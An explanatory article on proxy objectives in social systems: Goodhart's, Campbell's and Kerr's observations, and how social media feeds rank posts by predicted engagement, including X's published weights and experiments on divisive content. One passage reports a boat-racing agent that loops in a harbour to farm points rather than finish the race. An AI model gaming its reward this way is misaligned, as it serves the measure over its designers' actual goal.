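# Proxy objectives in complex social systems and how to specify what a system should optimise

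## What an objective function is and why social systems are given proxies

An objective function is a formula that gives every possible course of action a number, and optimising it means searching for the action with the highest number. Software that ranks social media posts or screens job applicants often relies on such a formula. Whoever writes it can rarely include everything that the system's owners and users want, so they choose something they can measure instead, and the system optimises that. This often works well enough, but in systems that serve large numbers of people it can go badly wrong, in ways that economists, psychologists and management scholars described long before software made the problem common.

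### From a goal to a formula

Take a school that the local authority judges by a maths test every June. The head has to decide how to divide up the week. Write $x$ for a timetable, $N$ for the number of pupils and $s_i(x)$ for the score that pupil $i$ would get under that timetable. The authority's formula might then be the average score:

$$J(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i(x)$$

$J$ is the objective function, and optimising it means looking for the $x$ that makes $J$ largest. The head could do this without a computer, by trying one timetable a year and keeping whichever did better. A program with a good simulation of the school could compare a million timetables overnight. The two differ in optimisation pressure, which is how hard and how widely a system searches for ways to raise its objective.

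Engineers often reverse the formula's sign, so that lower is better, and call it a loss function. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) treats "objective", "cost", "loss" and "reward" function as roughly equivalent names, though rewards are generally maximised and the others minimised. Training a machine learning model means using data to adjust its internal numbers in small steps to improve the formula's value.

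The school example involves four things that are easy to confuse. The goal is what the people responsible for the school, or affected by it, want from it, such as adults who can handle the mathematics they encounter in life. Mathematical ability is a construct, an abstract quality that people can measure only indirectly. The test score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. The objective function is the formula that turns scores into one number.

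Even when the proxy is the same test, the formula applied to the scores can change which pupil gets help. Suppose three pupils score 35, 48 and 80, and the pass mark is 50. Raising the weakest pupil's score by ten points adds 3.3 to the average but leaves the pass rate unchanged. Raising the middle pupil's score by two points adds less than one to the average but doubles the pass rate, from one in three to two in three. Switching the objective from the average to the pass rate therefore shifts help from the weakest pupil to the middle one.

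Designers use proxies because the search requires a number for every option, and that number must be available soon. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) points out that happiness, good judgment and autonomy are hard even to define, whereas clicks and watch time are easy to record. Recorded behaviour of this kind is called engagement, and many social media feeds optimise it. Proxies can also work well. Rudner and Toner observe that machine learning has advanced fastest on tasks with good-enough proxies, such as labelling a fixed set of images correctly as a stand-in for recognising any image.

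The proxy matched the goal less well in Amazon's experimental hiring tool. Amazon wanted the tool to rate strong candidates highly, but its engineers trained it on the résumés of people the company had already hired. According to Rudner and Toner, the resulting model rated résumés by their similarity to those of past hires and marked down phrases such as "women's chess club captain". The engineers took several months to discover this. It is unclear how much anyone used the tool in practice.

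That mismatch exists from the start, but another kind appears only when people try to raise the proxy. In the school example, suppose that an hour of ordinary teaching adds two points to a child's ability and two to the score, while an hour of drilling old test questions adds three points to the score and nothing to ability. Every hour that the head moves from teaching to drilling raises the score by one point and lowers ability by two. This is proxy failure, in which raising the proxy further lowers the goal. Scores tracked ability perfectly before anyone thought of drilling, so nobody could have seen the problem in past records. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once someone makes it a target.

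### What a game has that a school lacks

Proxies fail in games as well. Rudner and Toner describe a boat-racing video game in which software trained to collect points learned to loop endlessly in a harbour, repeatedly setting its boat on fire and never finishing the race. This failure was easy to notice and correct because everyone agreed that the boat should finish, anyone watching could see within minutes that it had not, and the designers could change the scoring and run the game again. The same holds for most machine parts, since it is easy to check whether, for example, a spring carries its load.

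Schools and social media feeds are both sociotechnical systems. Such systems include software and the people, organisations and rules around it, which react to the software and to each other. Five features make these systems harder to specify.

One reason social systems are given proxies is that many parties want different things from them. Kerr (1995), in *On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B*, retells the story of a boy who brought home a C in maths and whose parents sued the teacher. After six appeals within the school district and another year in court, the family had spent \$4,000 and the district \$8,500, and the C stood. The father had proposed a B as a compromise. The parents saw the grade as something to secure for their son, while the teacher had meant it as a record of what the boy knew. Whoever writes a formula that includes grades has to favour one of these uses over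 the other, whether or not they realise it.

Important effects also come late, or fall on people outside the system. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of scientists and engineers who set out to modernise the world and in doing so increased pollution and hastened climate change, which neither they nor the societies backing them had wanted. On a smaller scale, a school's June test cannot show whether a pupil will still use any mathematics at thirty. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that short-term and long-term well-being often conflict, so a system meant to serve well-being has to optimise over long periods. This leaves few chances to test and correct it.

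People, unlike machine parts, also react to being measured. An insurance company in Kerr's article wanted its staff to pay surgical claims accurately, so it counted returned cheques and letters of complaint. Customers who received too little complained, but those who received too much tended to keep quiet. New employees soon learned the office rule, "When in doubt, pay it out!" The count had been a fair sign of underpayment, but it led staff to overpay.

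A system can even change what people want, which weakens the case for making their wants its objective. Kerr describes students who have come to care far more about grades than about the knowledge grades are supposed to signify, because graduate schools, employers and parents all respond to grades. A school that surveyed these students and gave them what they asked for would be serving wishes it had helped to produce. Accounting researchers use the term surrogation for a related habit among managers, who come to treat a customer satisfaction score as though it were customer satisfaction. Hendrycks and colleagues say that online platforms addicted many users by maximising clicks as a stand-in for enjoyment, but they assert this more than they show it, and the evidence needs separate examination.

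The fifth feature is that people dispute what the goal means, even where they agree on the words. Kerr borrows a distinction from the sociologist Charles Perrow between official goals, which are vague enough that nobody objects, and operative goals, which commit someone to paying for something and giving up something else. "All Americans are entitled to health care" is an official goal, and support for it drops once it specifies who pays and which other aims will suffer. An objective function is an operative goal because it has to contain actual weights, so writing one tends to start the argument that people could avoid under the official wording. Kerr's own case against grades depends on an assumption about what universities are for, which he introduces with an "if".

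### Five early warnings

In their paper on public planning, *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning*, Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber (1973) argue that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity. They called the resulting problems "wicked". FoAM, a network of cultural laboratories, lists characteristics of wicked problems from the paper, including that they have no definitive formulation, no rule for when to stop and no ultimate test of a solution. Each attempt also has consequences, because planners cannot build a motorway to see how it works and then undo it.

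Even if that is right, a school system can still be optimised, but only for an objective that someone has chosen. Rittel and Webber reject talk of "optimal solutions" to social problems unless somebody imposes severe qualifications first, and an objective function is such a qualification. Once the authority has chosen average test scores as the objective, a best timetable exists, at least on paper. It is best only by that measure, and the dispute about what schooling is for remains open.

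Charles Goodhart's remark was much narrower and came from monetary policy. In the early 1970s, central banks began to control inflation by setting targets for the money supply. A country's money can be measured in several ways, and each bank tended to choose the measure that had so far kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and property bust of those years would have disturbed them anyway, but he was struck that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had targeted. This led him to say, at a conference in Sydney in 1975, that an observed regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

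Goodhart meant his law more or less as a joke, and says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. A monetary total chosen as a target for its excellent record probably owed some of that record to luck, so some decline was likely even if no bank or borrower had reacted. But the end of that luck would normally only bring the total back towards the others, whereas Goodhart reports that it became worse than them, though he gives no figures. He also noticed, as later users of the law often forget, that the authorities who set a target want to be seen to meet it and may overlook manipulation so that they can claim success.

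Kerr's article, also first published in 1975, describes a different problem, in which the reward is wrong from the start and no statistical relationship has to collapse. In his examples, society hopes that professors will teach well but rewards them almost entirely for research, and companies hope for long-term growth but reward quarterly earnings. Kerr partly blames a fascination with "objective" criteria and an overemphasis on whatever is easy to see. Publications, for example, are easier to count than good teaching. He adds that some rewarders are hypocrites who are getting what they wanted all along, and that others put fairness ahead of efficiency.

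Kerr's evidence is a collection of cases, and some prove less than they suggest. In Broward County, Florida, psychiatrists earned \$325 for finding an elderly or disabled person incompetent and \$125 for finding them competent, and 570 of the 598 proceedings completed in 1993 ended in a finding of incapacity. The fees may not explain that rate, because Kerr gives no figure for a county that paid a flat fee, and perhaps only the clearest cases reach a hearing. *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B* (Boettger and Greer, 1994) raises a more basic objection, arguing that organisations often need to serve two contradictory goals at once. A reward that looks foolish against one goal may be protecting the other. Anyone planning to correct an objective should therefore first find out what purpose the apparent mistake serves.

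In 1976 Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate government programmes, argued that the more heavily people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the indicator, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. In one of his cases, private contractors in Texarkana taught children who had fallen behind and were paid according to each pupil's gain in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to questions on the final test. To show how an indicator can distort the process itself, Campbell described police forces judged by the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to more unsolved burglaries, some of which he had probably not committed, so the measure distorted sentencing as well as the crime statistics.

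Campbell called his evidence mainly anecdotal. *Better Tests Don't Guarantee Better Instruction*, published by the educators' association ASCD, describes a firmer check, which is to look at results on a second test that nobody has reason to target. Gains on high-stakes state tests do not appear to carry over to lower-stakes ones. Two tests may cover different material, so the gap alone cannot show whether the gains came from coaching or from real but narrow learning. It is still evidence against treating gains on the high-stakes tests as general improvement.

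The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart or Campbell, wrote the sentence that most people now quote as Goodhart's law: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ..." McIntyre (2000), a Cambridge mathematician, notes that she was following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. Her article, *Audit in the British University system* (Strathern, 1997), concerns the spread of official scrutiny over British universities. According to its abstract, this scrutiny examined the institution's provision for education more than the education itself. Her wording is memorable partly because it omits Goodhart's "tend to", and with it any question of degree. A school test under pressure usually still carries some information, and the designer needs to know how much and for how long.

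### An order of work

These difficulties suggest an order in which to proceed. The designer first decides the goal and who has the right to set it, because better measurement cannot make up for a goal that the people affected never accepted. The next step is to find proxies for the goal and a formula to combine them. The designer then has to ask whether the measure will still track the goal once a system optimises it, a problem the central banks ran into. Formal models of proxy failure help with this question. Some of what people want will be hard to write down at all, and a system may be able to learn that part from their choices and judgments. Errors will remain, so it makes sense to limit how hard the system optimises, or to add constraints that it must respect whatever it would gain by breaking them. The last step is to test the system with real users for long enough that slow effects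 appear.

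## How a social media feed is given engagement as its objective

A social media feed is the list of posts that people see when they open Facebook, X or TikTok. A recommender system, which is software that selects and orders items for each user, builds a new list on every visit. Users may want news, contact with friends or a pleasant ten minutes, but nobody can measure how well each post provides these, so the system ranks posts largely by how much it predicts the user will engage with them.

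### From millions of posts to one ordered list

Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2026), in *Agentic AI*, note that by the 2010s the largest platforms held hundreds of millions of items, too many for one ranking model to assess on every visit. The software first uses a quicker method, called retrieval, to pick out a much smaller set of candidates. X gathers candidates for its main feed from the accounts the user follows and from the rest of the platform.

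*Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca, 2026) describes the standard way to search such a large stock. One neural network turns each user into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each item. The software multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Suppose each list has only two numbers, one for football and one for cooking. A user at (0.9, 0.1) and a football post at (0.8, 0.2) give 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74, while a cooking post at (0.1, 0.9) gives 0.18, so the football post becomes a candidate. Real lists are longer, and training sets their values from past behaviour, so a single number may not match a recognisable topic such as football.

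A second model then predicts, for each candidate, the probability of each action the user might take. Engineers train it on records of what past users saw and what they did next. Researchers call these records implicit feedback because the users never had to rate anything.

The ranking formula multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

$$\text{score}(u,i)=\sum_{a} w_a \, P(a \mid u,i)$$

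Here $u$ is the user, $i$ is the post, $a$ runs over the possible actions, $P(a \mid u,i)$ is the predicted probability that this user takes that action on this post, and $w_a$ is the weight the company gives the action. This score is the objective function of the ranking step. The software sorts the candidates by score, removes posts that break the platform's rules, and shows the rest from highest score to lowest.

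For example, two posts might be candidates for the top place in a feed. The model gives post 1 a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment, and post 2 a 4% chance of a like and a 3% chance of a comment.

| | Post 1 | Post 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Like and comment both weighted 1 | 0.10 + 0.01 = **0.11** | 0.04 + 0.03 = 0.07 |
| Like weighted 1, comment weighted 15 | 0.10 + 0.15 = 0.25 | 0.04 + 0.45 = **0.49** |

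The user and the posts are the same in both rows, but the winner changes. The posts tie at a comment weight of 3, where both score 0.13. A company that raises the weight from 2 to 4 therefore shows this user a different post, even if its prediction model is perfectly accurate before and after. The weights determine what people see, but data about clicks and comments cannot establish what the weights should be.

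Companies choose between weights largely by experiment. In an A/B test, the company assigns users to two groups at random, gives each group a different version of the system for a few weeks and compares the results. A holiday or an election affects both groups alike, so a clear difference between them probably comes from the change. But the company still has to choose which metric to judge the versions by. A comment weight of 15 will probably beat a weight of 1 if the metric is comments per user, but either could win if it is minutes spent in the app.

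An engagement-driven feed can have two objectives, one in the ranking formula and another in the rule for launching changes. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021) describes companies tracking a headline measure and preferring to launch changes that improve it. Each successful change becomes part of the version that the next change has to beat. Over hundreds of tests, staff search for whatever raises the measure, which might include brighter notification badges or videos that play automatically. This adds optimisation pressure that isn't visible in the ranking formula.

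### Clicks, then time, then conversation

The earliest feeds mostly counted clicks. YouTube relied heavily on click-through rate, the share of people who click on a video when they see it listed. Users click before they have seen the item, so a click measures how inviting the title looks. According to Stray and colleagues, optimising for clicks rewarded attention-grabbing titles whether or not the content was good.

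To reduce clickbait, Yahoo and Facebook both used dwell time as a ranking signal. Dwell time is how long a user spends on a page before returning to the list of recommendations, and a reader who feels cheated by a headline tends to return quickly. Facebook also compared how often people clicked a post with how often they shared it, since people seldom share an article that has disappointed them. Neither measure captured clickbait fully. Stray and colleagues report that by 2021 most large systems had moved on to classifiers, models that learn to recognise clickbait from examples labelled by people, and that these worked better than hand-made measures alone.

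YouTube made a similar move around 2011 and 2012, when it replaced click-through rate with watch time and session length as its main targets. Suppose 10% of the people who see a misleading thumbnail click on it and watch for 20 seconds on average, while 4% of those who see an honest one click and watch for five minutes. The misleading video gets more clicks, but it averages only 2 seconds of watch time per showing, compared with 12 for the honest video.

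Gamba and colleagues find two explanations for the switch to watch time, both of which may be true. Watch time was a better sign that viewers had found a video worth finishing, and longer sessions lead directly to more advertising, whereas a click on a single video does not. YouTube was then trying to make its advertising business work at scale. Which reason weighed more matters because a company that adopts watch time because viewers seem happier has grounds to drop it if they turn out not to be, while one that adopts it for revenue does not. Gamba and colleagues regard it as unresolved whether watch time tracks satisfaction better or favours videos that hold people's attention but that they do not value afterwards. Watch time also has an obvious weakness, since a video that answers a question in its ninth minute gets more of it than one that answers in thirty seconds.

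Other platforms also began using people's behaviour to infer what they wanted. Instagram replaced its newest-first feed with engagement ranking in 2016, and TikTok built its main feed almost entirely on how people behaved within each session, regardless of who their friends were.

Time spent on the feed counts an hour of idle scrolling the same as an hour of talking to friends, and Facebook's next change responded to this flaw. In January 2018 the company announced that its feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversation between friends and family. Stray and colleagues call this an explicit proxy for well-being. They wrote in 2021 that Facebook had published nothing about the results of the change, although so many people used the feed that the effects could have been large.

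Some of that information came out later the same year, when Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, passed internal documents to the press. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz reported in the *Wall Street Journal* in September 2021 that the formula gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text, and thirty for a substantial comment or message, with multipliers based on how close the two people were. The documents also suggested a more self-interested motive. Likes, comments and reshares had fallen during 2017, and the company feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook.

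A formula that gives thirty points to a long comment does so whether the comment is furious or kind. According to the same reporting, Facebook's own researchers warned that publishers and political parties were shifting towards outrage because it now reached more people. One Polish party's social media team estimated that the negative share of its posts had risen from 50% to 80%, and attributed this to the ranking change. This is the party's own account, and parties have other reasons to attack their opponents, so it cannot show how much of the shift Facebook caused. Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions. Still, its researchers had found that people who depended on the measure had learned what it rewarded, as happened at Kerr's insurance company when it counted complaints.

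Each of these measures addressed a real fault in the one it replaced or joined. Stray and colleagues criticise this pattern as reactive, because companies fix problems one at a time and often only after they have become widespread. A fix can also create a new problem that is harder to measure. Stray and colleagues suggest that moving from clicks to time in the app may have reduced clickbait but increased addiction. A platform can count misleading headlines fairly easily, but it would have to define addiction before it could count addicted users.

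### What X's published code discloses

For most platforms, outsiders know the weights only through leaks. The main exception is X, which published part of its ranking code in 2023, when it was still called Twitter. CSMaP's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, from a research centre at New York University, reports an early reading of the code in which a like was worth half a retweet, a reply was worth 27 retweets, and a reply that the original author answered was worth 75. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm* notes that the company had already changed the file containing the weights once since releasing it, and that platforms adjust such weights often.

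X later rebuilt the system around a single large model of the kind that powers chatbots. *X just open sourced its algorithm*, from the newsletter helloai, quotes the company's claim to have removed "every single hand-engineered feature", meaning the signals that engineers had designed one by one. People still had to set the weights that combine the model's predictions. X published the working values of these weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in the Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times as much as a like").

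The August column below draws mainly on Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*, which rounds some figures. The later values come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, an X user who reads each release with the help of an AI model. His account is the most recent, from early December 2026, but it is one person's reading of a very large body of code.

| Predicted action | August 2026 | Early December 2026 |
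|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Send by direct message | 5 | 5 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 20 |
| Block the author | −31 | −31.2 |
| Tap "not interested" | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | −59 | −58.8 |
| Report the post | −234 | −234 |

Mick also lists 20 points for a reply between two people who follow each other, 0.274 for a click and nothing for a bookmark.

The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular user will take an action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already received. Many people divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. On the December values, if the model raises its estimate of the chance of a report by one in ten thousand, the post loses 0.0234 points, about as much as it would gain from a rise of 3.3 percentage points in the predicted chance of a like.

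The weights also don't directly show how much X values each action. According to the same blog post, X's engineers explain in the code that the weights also account for how common an action is. Very few users report any given post, so the predicted chance of a report would hardly affect the score without a large weight. Only the relative sizes of the weights matter, because doubling all of them would leave the order of posts unchanged. Between August and December, X raised the "not interested" penalty, which Mick presents as a tightening. The penalty did grow relative to most of the other weights, but it fell from 86 to 79 times the weight of a like, because X raised the weight of a like by a larger proportion.

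The record of changes also shows X trying to repair its proxy. Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* quotes Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, as saying in August 2026 that the reply predictor had been the largest contributor to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke anger to draw a response. The company knew that angry replies led people to see more ragebait. Bier said it responded by multiplying the reply prediction by 15 when the post came from a friend, and he claimed that ragebait then fell by an order of magnitude. He gave no data in the post, and Engadget's writer had noticed no such improvement. By December, X was also labelling posts that solicit replies. According to X's description, these posts earn no points for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that the company had activated the penalty.

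In October 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, announced a model that better predicts how long someone will spend on a post, and another to identify posts people read to the end. These models move X back towards using dwell time. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* notes that an outrageous claim or a deliberately suspenseful story can hold attention as well as a useful explanation can. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* points out that X did not say how much influence the new predictions would have, or whether every user already had them. In the December code, Mick found that opening a post and staying at least ten seconds earned 0.385 points, and that X had set the score for finishing a video to zero.

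Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reports that the release leaves out the systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules, because X fears that spammers would use them. Outsiders can now see what X rewards, but they cannot fully reconstruct why a particular post disappeared. They also cannot tell from the weights how the feed affects its readers, because measuring that takes experiments on users.

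### Why companies keep using engagement

The first argument for using engagement as the objective is that it produces a lot of data. Someone who scrolls past two hundred posts in an evening leaves a record of interest or indifference for each one, but would probably abandon a survey after ten questions. A platform with many users and millions of new posts needs this much data because it has to make a prediction for almost every possible pairing of user and post. Gamba and colleagues cite research from 2008 which found that behaviour also avoids the problem that people use rating scales differently, so that one person gives three stars where another would give five.

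Records of engagement also arrive immediately. A company can learn within days whether a new version of its feed produces more comments, but it has to wait a year to learn whether people are glad they used it a year earlier. De Pasquale and colleagues say that researchers are trying to optimise for long-term satisfaction, but that scarce data and delayed feedback make this difficult. A slow measure also leaves mistakes in place for longer, which harms users.

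Another argument for using engagement is that staff find it hard to bias the measurement towards their own tastes. An employee who labels posts as "healthy" or "worthwhile" has to judge what is good for people, and technology company employees are not representative of the public. Even Stray and colleagues, who want platforms to look beyond engagement, warn that current efforts to build values into feeds favour the designers' moral views and the problems that affect their social circles. Counting comments requires no such judgment, but this protects only partly against bias because the same staff choose the weights, and giving comments a weight of 15 expresses an opinion about what matters as much as a label does.

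Engagement also helps fund the service, because people who stay longer see more advertisements. But Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) observe in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* that, in many settings, better selection of content does not translate directly into revenue. Subscription services need people to keep subscribing, and even services funded by advertising often use one system to choose the posts and a separate one to choose the advertisements. A company could therefore give up some engagement without a proportional loss of income, though how much would depend on the company.

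The moral argument is that behaviour shows what people choose. Economists call this revealed preference and distinguish it from stated preference, which is what people say they want. A man may say in a survey that he wants documentaries but watch football every night, and it is not obvious that a platform should follow his survey answer. Ranking by what he watches treats him as an adult who can decide how to spend his evenings. Blocks and "not interested" taps are choices too, so a formula that includes them can also respect what people refuse.

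This argument is strong against anyone who would replace users' choices with their own, but it depends heavily on behavioural data showing what users want. People can only choose among the posts they see, and they give more attention to those at the top, so the data partly reflect the previous version of the feed. Many people also say they watch more television than they endorse on reflection, and Stray and colleagues think the same is true of some social media users. Behaviour is good evidence of what someone will do next but weaker evidence of what they would want on reflection. Facebook now collects some evidence of both. Meta's *Your Algorithm, Your Words* (2026) says that its ranking infers interests from likes, comments, viewing and thousands of other signals, and that users can now also type what they want to see more or less of. These requests supplement the behavioural signals rather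 than replace them.

Critics of engagement also have to say what feeds should optimise for instead, a question Stray and colleagues raise in their 2022 paper. A rule against promoting falsehoods is easy to agree on, but it does not determine which of ten thousand true stories a news feed should show first. To rank them, the software needs a number for each story, for every user, within a fraction of a second. Engagement provides that number, so anyone who wants to remove it has to find a replacement.

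## What ranking by engagement does to users and to public debate

A feed that ranks posts by predicted engagement shows people more of what they respond to, but their responses may not reflect what they want, and what they want may not be good for everyone else. Critics often claim together that engagement ranking selects divisive posts, that users dislike the selection, and that it changes people's political attitudes or damages their health. Any of these claims could be true without the others, and the evidence for them differs a good deal.

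### How longer use can bring less benefit

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with the example of a guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of crisps at a party. The host cannot tell from the empty bowl whether refilling it would please the guest or make it harder for them to stop. The paper models a feed's user as having an impulsive self, which wants the next item, and a reflective self, which cares how the whole visit turns out.

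The user sees one item after another. Each item is worth $\bar v$ on average to the reflective self, and viewing it means giving up $W$, the value of whatever the user would otherwise be doing. After each item, the reflective self still wants more with probability $q$. Once it has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, and the user still gives up $W$ for each one. The reflective self may not be able to leave, because with probability $p$ an item appeals to the impulsive self, which moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide. Kleinberg and colleagues call $p$ the moreishness of the content.

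Each visit therefore has a wanted part, which lasts $1/(1-q)$ items on average, and an unwanted part, which lasts $p/(1-p)$. Write $T$ for the number of items and $S$ for the net benefit to the reflective self. For someone who visits at all:

$$E[T]=\frac{1}{1-q}+\frac{p}{1-p} \qquad\qquad E[S]=\frac{\bar v-W}{1-q}-\frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, and it stays away if $E[S]$ would be negative.

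Suppose $W$ is 1, $\bar v$ is 1.5 and $q$ is 0.9. The reflective self then wants ten items on average and gains half a unit from each. The table shows what happens if the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness ($p$) | Items per visit | Net benefit per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

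Visits get longer as the benefit to the user shrinks, peaking at 15 items, where the benefit is zero. Beyond that point the user quits altogether. This may be why, as Kleinberg and colleagues remark, the people who announce that they are deleting their accounts are often the ones who used them most.

The platform could also have reached 14 items by improving its content. If $p$ stays at zero and $q$ rises to about 0.93, visits again average 14 items, but the benefit is 7 instead of 1. The company's records of session length would be identical in both cases, and both changes would pass an A/B test that used session length as its metric.

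Making content more moreish can benefit the user, because the same qualities can make an item harder to put down and more worth seeing. Suppose each item's value rises by 0.4 times $p$. As $p$ increases from 0 to 0.5, the benefit climbs from 5 to 6. It then falls, reaching zero when $p$ is just under 0.9, while visits lengthen throughout. A company that started at $p = 0$ and checked its users' happiness after the first few changes would find that engagement was an excellent proxy. The proxy would begin to fail only later, as the company kept raising $p$.

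Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform only wants to make its users happy, so the problem does not depend on greed. But their model does not measure how moreish any real feed is. They also treat the reflective self's preferences as the person's actual ones, which a defender of revealed preference would dispute, and they assume that people correctly foresee what an average visit is worth to them. Someone who underestimates the unwanted part of a visit could keep returning to a feed that leaves them worse off, which the model rules out.

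In *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, Lerman (2026) suggests that feeds will drift towards users' impulses. Fast, emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgments because they are more frequent and more alike across people, so a system that learns to predict behaviour will learn mostly about reactions. Lerman also cites the MusicLab experiment, in which a website ranked unknown songs by earlier downloads. Songs that happened to gain an early lead attracted more listeners, so popularity varied widely between identical versions of the site, and a song's quality was a poor guide to its popularity.

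None of this covers harm to other people. Even if a reader enjoys an insult aimed at the opposing political party, both in the moment and on reflection, the insult may still make public debate worse.

### Whether engagement ranking selects divisive posts

Angry posts tend to receive more engagement, but that alone does not show that a ranking system promotes them, because users may have chosen to follow angry accounts. There was similar doubt about the theory that YouTube's recommendations led viewers towards extremism. Later studies found that many people reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites.

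*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two versions of the same person's feed. In February 2023 the researchers asked 806 American Twitter users to install a browser extension that collected the first ten tweets engagement ranking would have shown them. The researchers also retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts each user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

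Tweets in the engagement feed expressed more anger than those in the chronological feed, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD). The standard deviation here measures how widely tweets in the chronological feed varied, and researchers often treat 0.2 SD as a small difference and 0.8 SD as a large one. The engagement tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, each by 0.24 SD. Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75 SD. Readers' own politics might bias their judgments, so the researchers had the language model GPT-4 answer the same questions about the tweets, and the results were similar.

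The comparison may understate the effect. If engagement ranking has led people to write angrier tweets or follow angrier accounts, the chronological feed contains some of that anger too. But the participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users overall, and the audit took place before X rebuilt its ranking system and published penalties for blocks and reports. The size of the difference on X today is therefore uncertain.

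Evidence from Meta's platforms is more mixed. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds around the 2020 US election. On Facebook these users saw less uncivil content, which fits the finding from Twitter. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Meta's usual ranking had apparently been reducing both, perhaps because it took account of more than predicted engagement. Divisive, political and untrustworthy content are different categories, so a feed can promote one while reducing another.

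If hostile posts themselves increase engagement, a system that maximises engagement will tend to select them. To test whether they do, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people to install a browser extension. For six weeks, it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from a randomly chosen group. "Toxic" here means rude or disrespectful enough that some readers might leave the discussion. The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, and lowered the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%.

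An index combining time spent, posts, reactions, advertisements seen and similar measures fell by 0.054 SD. The overall effect is small, but people spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other websites, mainly other social media. Their own posts and comments became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so hostility may spread from what people read to what they write. However, *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), which reports another large field experiment, found that toxic sharing fell more because people viewed fewer posts than because they became less likely to share toxic ones.

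*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (Grüning and Katsaros, 2026) reports two larger trials that found no such effect on Nextdoor, a network on which neighbours use their real names. Each trial had 100,000 members. The filter in the first trial acted only after somebody reported a comment, and it reduced views of offensive comments by only 12%. The filter in the second scored posts as soon as members wrote them, and it reduced views of offensive posts by 95%. Members in both trials visited, read and wrote no less, and they created as much offensive content as before. The trials were large enough to detect effects of 0.02 SD, so they would probably have detected an effect as large as the one in the browser experiment.

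The difference may lie in how much hostile content there was to remove. In the first trial, unfiltered Nextdoor members saw about 360 comments a month, and only two or three of them were offensive by the trial's definition. The second trial's filter acted on posts that scored at least 0.7 for toxicity, whereas the browser extension hid everything above 0.3. The two used different scoring software, but the extension clearly hid much milder content. Hostility seems to raise engagement where it is common, and it may be too rare to matter on a network where neighbours are identified by name.

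Critics' best-supported claim is that engagement ranking selects for angry and hostile posts. On Twitter in 2023, it showed users more of these posts than a chronological feed of the same accounts would have. How far this holds on other platforms depends on their content and on what else their ranking formulas include.

### Whether users dislike the result

Milli and colleagues also asked users whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one they had read. Across all tweets, users in this sample slightly preferred those in the engagement feed, by 0.06 SD. For political tweets the preference reversed, and users rated the engagement feed's selection 0.18 SD lower. They also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading the engagement feed's tweets, but also happier.

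The researchers then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets that the user had said they most wanted. It contained less anger and less hostility between parties than the engagement feed. Almost all of that reduction came from dropping tweets by the user's political opponents and tweets that attacked the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A feed based on stated wishes might therefore be more pleasant for each user but also more one-sided. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and engagement ranking had picked half of them. A platform with more tweets to choose from might find civil ones from opponents that users would welcome.

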